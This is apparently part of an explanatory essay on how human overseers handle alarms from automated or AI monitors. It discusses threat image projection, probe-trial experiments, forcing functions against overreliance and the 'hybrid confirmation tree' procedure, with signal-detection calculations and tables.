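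People solve written problems of this kind more often when the numbers are natural frequencies, although many still get them wrong. In monitoring, though, an overseer who has investigated hundreds of alarms may already know that most are false, so natural frequencies should mainly help new staff, or anyone using a monitor whose settings have just changed. Overseers can use them to decide how far to move their threshold after an alarm, but the frequencies don't make it easier to tell a true alarm from a false one. Overseers also need to know how much harm a miss could do, or they may decide that an alarm with a 9% chance of being true isn't worth checking.

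Designers could also make the most valid cue the easiest to see. Bryant found that far more people relied on the best cue when it was the soldiers' uniform. This supports the idea only indirectly, because he changed which cue was valid, not how visible it was. The design could backfire if an enemy learned to fake the most visible cue.

Some displays show people which parts of an image they have not yet looked at, to keep them from ending a search too early. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes four experiments with such feedback. It seemed to help in the first, but small changes to the feedback or the images removed the benefit, and people sometimes did worse with it.

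### Adding known threats to the work

People who rarely see a threat require more evidence before they report one. Employers can make threats seem more common by adding fake ones. Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that the method also gives screeners feedback, which they otherwise seldom get because real threats are rare.

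In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether added targets help people find the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. They saw 250 ordinary images without feedback, and only 10% of these contained a T. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 images with feedback. Some students saw the added images scattered among the ordinary ones, and every added image contained a T. Others saw them in a single burst halfway through, and half contained a T. Both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

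In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the added targets were the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. An airport that inserted only images of guns might therefore do little to help screeners find bombs.

In the third experiment, the researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 students. One letter made up 80% of the added targets, and another made up the remaining 20%.

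| Measure | Without added targets | With added targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary targets found | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary targets missed because the student never looked at them | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Items examined when there was no target (out of 24) | 16.5 | 16.8 |

Students did not examine significantly more items, but they looked first at items that resembled the letter most often added. The added targets therefore seem to have changed where students looked more than how long they searched.

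A fourth experiment tested whether the feedback was necessary. Without it, students still became better at finding the letter added often, but not the one added rarely. Becker and colleagues conclude that added targets work mainly by making people expect targets more often, and that feedback makes the added targets more effective.

Becker and colleagues think the added targets improved sensitivity, because hits rose and false alarms did not. But false alarms were so rare that the researchers could not calculate d′. If students in the third experiment began with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a change in threshold alone could have raised their hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6% and their false-alarm rate to only about 1.8%. That is roughly one extra false alarm per student, which would be easy to miss. The eye movements are better evidence that students were searching more effectively.

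False alarms rose when Wolfe and colleagues tested bursts of frequent targets with harder images of simulated baggage. According to Caruso and colleagues, these bursts lowered the threshold for reporting a target, and it stayed lower when targets became rare again.

Adding enough threats at work may be hard. With the scattered targets, 75 of the 300 images in Becker's first experiment contained a T. To match this, an airport would have to put a fake weapon in about one bag in four. Becker and colleagues report that airports that had adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it, but detailed performance data are secret, and the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways.

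Adding a second person may be a better use of resources than adding test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed fewer targets than individuals, and an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type. But according to Becker and colleagues, other researchers found that a second reader did not reduce the effect of rarity, and having two people check everything may be too expensive.

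### Making people think before they accept an answer

An overseer who sees the monitor's answer immediately may never form an independent judgement. Designers can make this less likely by adding a *cognitive forcing function*, such as asking for the overseer's own answer first, delaying the monitor's answer, or showing it only on request.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that forcing functions can reduce overreliance on AI. They argued that people form a general opinion of an AI system's competence instead of evaluating each answer, and may trust it more simply because it gives explanations. If so, better explanations will not be enough, because people also need a reason to think about them, which forcing functions are meant to provide.

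But people who rely less on an AI's wrong answers may also reject more of its right ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets from earlier studies. In six, the same people had judged each case both with and without the AI's advice, so their changes of mind could be seen directly. For the other four, the paper estimated these changes by comparing people who received advice with people who did not.

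When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. If we count accepting a right answer as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm, these averages give a d′ of about 0.4, meaning people were not very good at knowing when to change their minds, and a c of about 0.6, meaning they were reluctant to do so.

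Asking overseers to judge first may therefore protect against the monitor's mistakes, but much of its good advice may go unused. The analysis did not compare judging first with seeing the advice first, so it does not show that judging first makes people stubborn.

### Keeping human and AI judgements separate

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure called a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI system judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie, so nobody has to decide whether to believe the AI. The result is the same as a majority vote among the two people and the AI.

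Suppose each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. The chance that the final answer is right is

accuracy = pa + p²(1 − a) + (1 − p)ap

The three terms cover the ways to reach a right answer:

- The first person and the AI are both right.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person supports the first.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person supports the AI.

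In the earlier example, the sailor alone was right 77% of the time and the software 84%. If a second, equally good sailor decided the contacts on which they disagreed, the procedure would be right about 89% of the time. The second sailor would have to judge 32% of the contacts. One sailor could do as well by combining the evidence perfectly, but people rarely do.

Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. Their ten data sets contained 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. In four of the sets, doctors judged skin lesions or growths seen during a colonoscopy. In the other six, people judged online reviews, news headlines and possible deepfake videos, or predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with those of every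 possible pair of people who had judged it without AI.

The confirmation tree was more accurate in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Its hit rate was higher in every set, but its false-alarm rate was lower in only five. More hits without more false alarms would suggest better sensitivity, so in the other five sets a lower threshold may explain part of the gain.

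In four of the studies, the AI also explained its answers in some versions, which gave 16 comparisons. The confirmation tree was more accurate in 11 of them, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three.

### When the advantage disappears

All three of those losses came from a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time, but people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so a second person was almost guessing and could not break ties well. With these figures, the formula gives the confirmation tree an accuracy of about 69%, far below the AI's 87%.

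The formula also implies that the procedure beats the AI alone only when the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of a person's odds. If people are right 70% of the time, their odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33, and the square is 5.44. The procedure then beats the AI only if the AI is right less than about 84% of the time.

Across the ten data sets, the AI alone was right in 77% of cases on average. A rough calculation from the reported averages gives 77% for the confirmation tree and about 74% for the usual arrangement, in which people decide with the AI's advice. The tree therefore seems to have been more accurate than people with advice, but on average no more accurate than the AI alone. An employer might still prefer the tree to the AI alone, for example because the law requires a person to make the decision.

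The tiebreaker's skill also matters. Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. The table shows how much more accurate the confirmation tree was than giving the first person AI advice.

| First person | Weak tiebreaker | Average tiebreaker | Strong tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 points | +9.3 points | +17.0 points |
| Average | −3.3 points | +3.3 points | +9.7 points |
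| Strong | −2.9 points | +2.1 points | +5.6 points |

A team with a few excellent overseers should therefore use them to break ties. But these calculations use data from people who worked alone. Real tiebreakers would know they were seeing only disputed cases, which might change their threshold.

The comparison also favours the confirmation tree because the tree uses a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, while the usual arrangement uses one person throughout. A fairer test would let the person who receives AI advice consult a colleague equally often.

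A majority vote also treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. Suppose each person and the AI catch 80% of threats and flag 10% of harmless cases, with independent errors. The confirmation tree would catch 90% of threats and flag 3% of harmless cases. If the team instead acted whenever the first person or the AI flagged a case, it would catch 96% of threats and act on 19% of harmless cases. That might be the better rule if a miss would be disastrous, though nobody would review a threat that both had missed.

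### Time, workload and fading gains

The confirmation tree requires a person to judge every case without help. That is possible for mammograms or bags, but not for the 79,000 alerts a day at the security centre that Yang and colleagues studied. A centre like that could use it only for a small group of important alerts. The tree could save work on images that two people already check, because the second person would see only the disputed ones.

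Adding threats takes less time per case, but the extra work continues for as long as the method is used. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, students took about 8% longer to decide that an ordinary image had no target when the session included added targets. They also had to go through 50 extra images, with three seconds of feedback after each. Threat image projection uses bags that screeners would check anyway, but each false alarm it encourages means searching another harmless bag.

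A burst of practice needs repeating less often if its effects last. In the study that Scientific American described, researchers tested new airport officers on only one more set of images after the burst, so the effect they found might not last until the next shift. Training can also be too narrow. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes 16 volunteers who became better at finding knives in X-ray images but lost the improvement when the knives changed size. Training therefore needs varied examples, and employers have to test whether it works on threats that trainees have not seen.

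### What to measure first

Before choosing a remedy, a team can measure its overseers' hits and false alarms on cases where it already knows whether there was a threat. It could use old cases that investigators have resolved, or create test threats. The cases should look like ordinary work, and threats should be almost as rare as they normally are, because overseers who expect half the cases to be threats will use a different threshold. The team should also include cases that the monitor gets wrong, and record how overseers perform with and without the monitor.

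The table shows why both rates matter. Two hypothetical training courses raise the hit rate by the same amount.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| After course A | 75% | 11% | 1.90 | 0.28 |
| After course B | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 |

Course A only made overseers more willing to report a threat. The employer might have achieved the same by telling staff to report more doubtful cases. Course B made overseers better at telling threats from harmless cases.

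A team needs many test threats to detect such differences. With 20 threats, a measured hit rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points in either direction. With 100, the margin is about 8 points, but if only 2% of cases are threats, overseers have to judge 5,000 cases to see that many. Most teams will therefore have to combine results from several overseers. They will also have to repeat the test a few months later to see whether any improvement has lasted.
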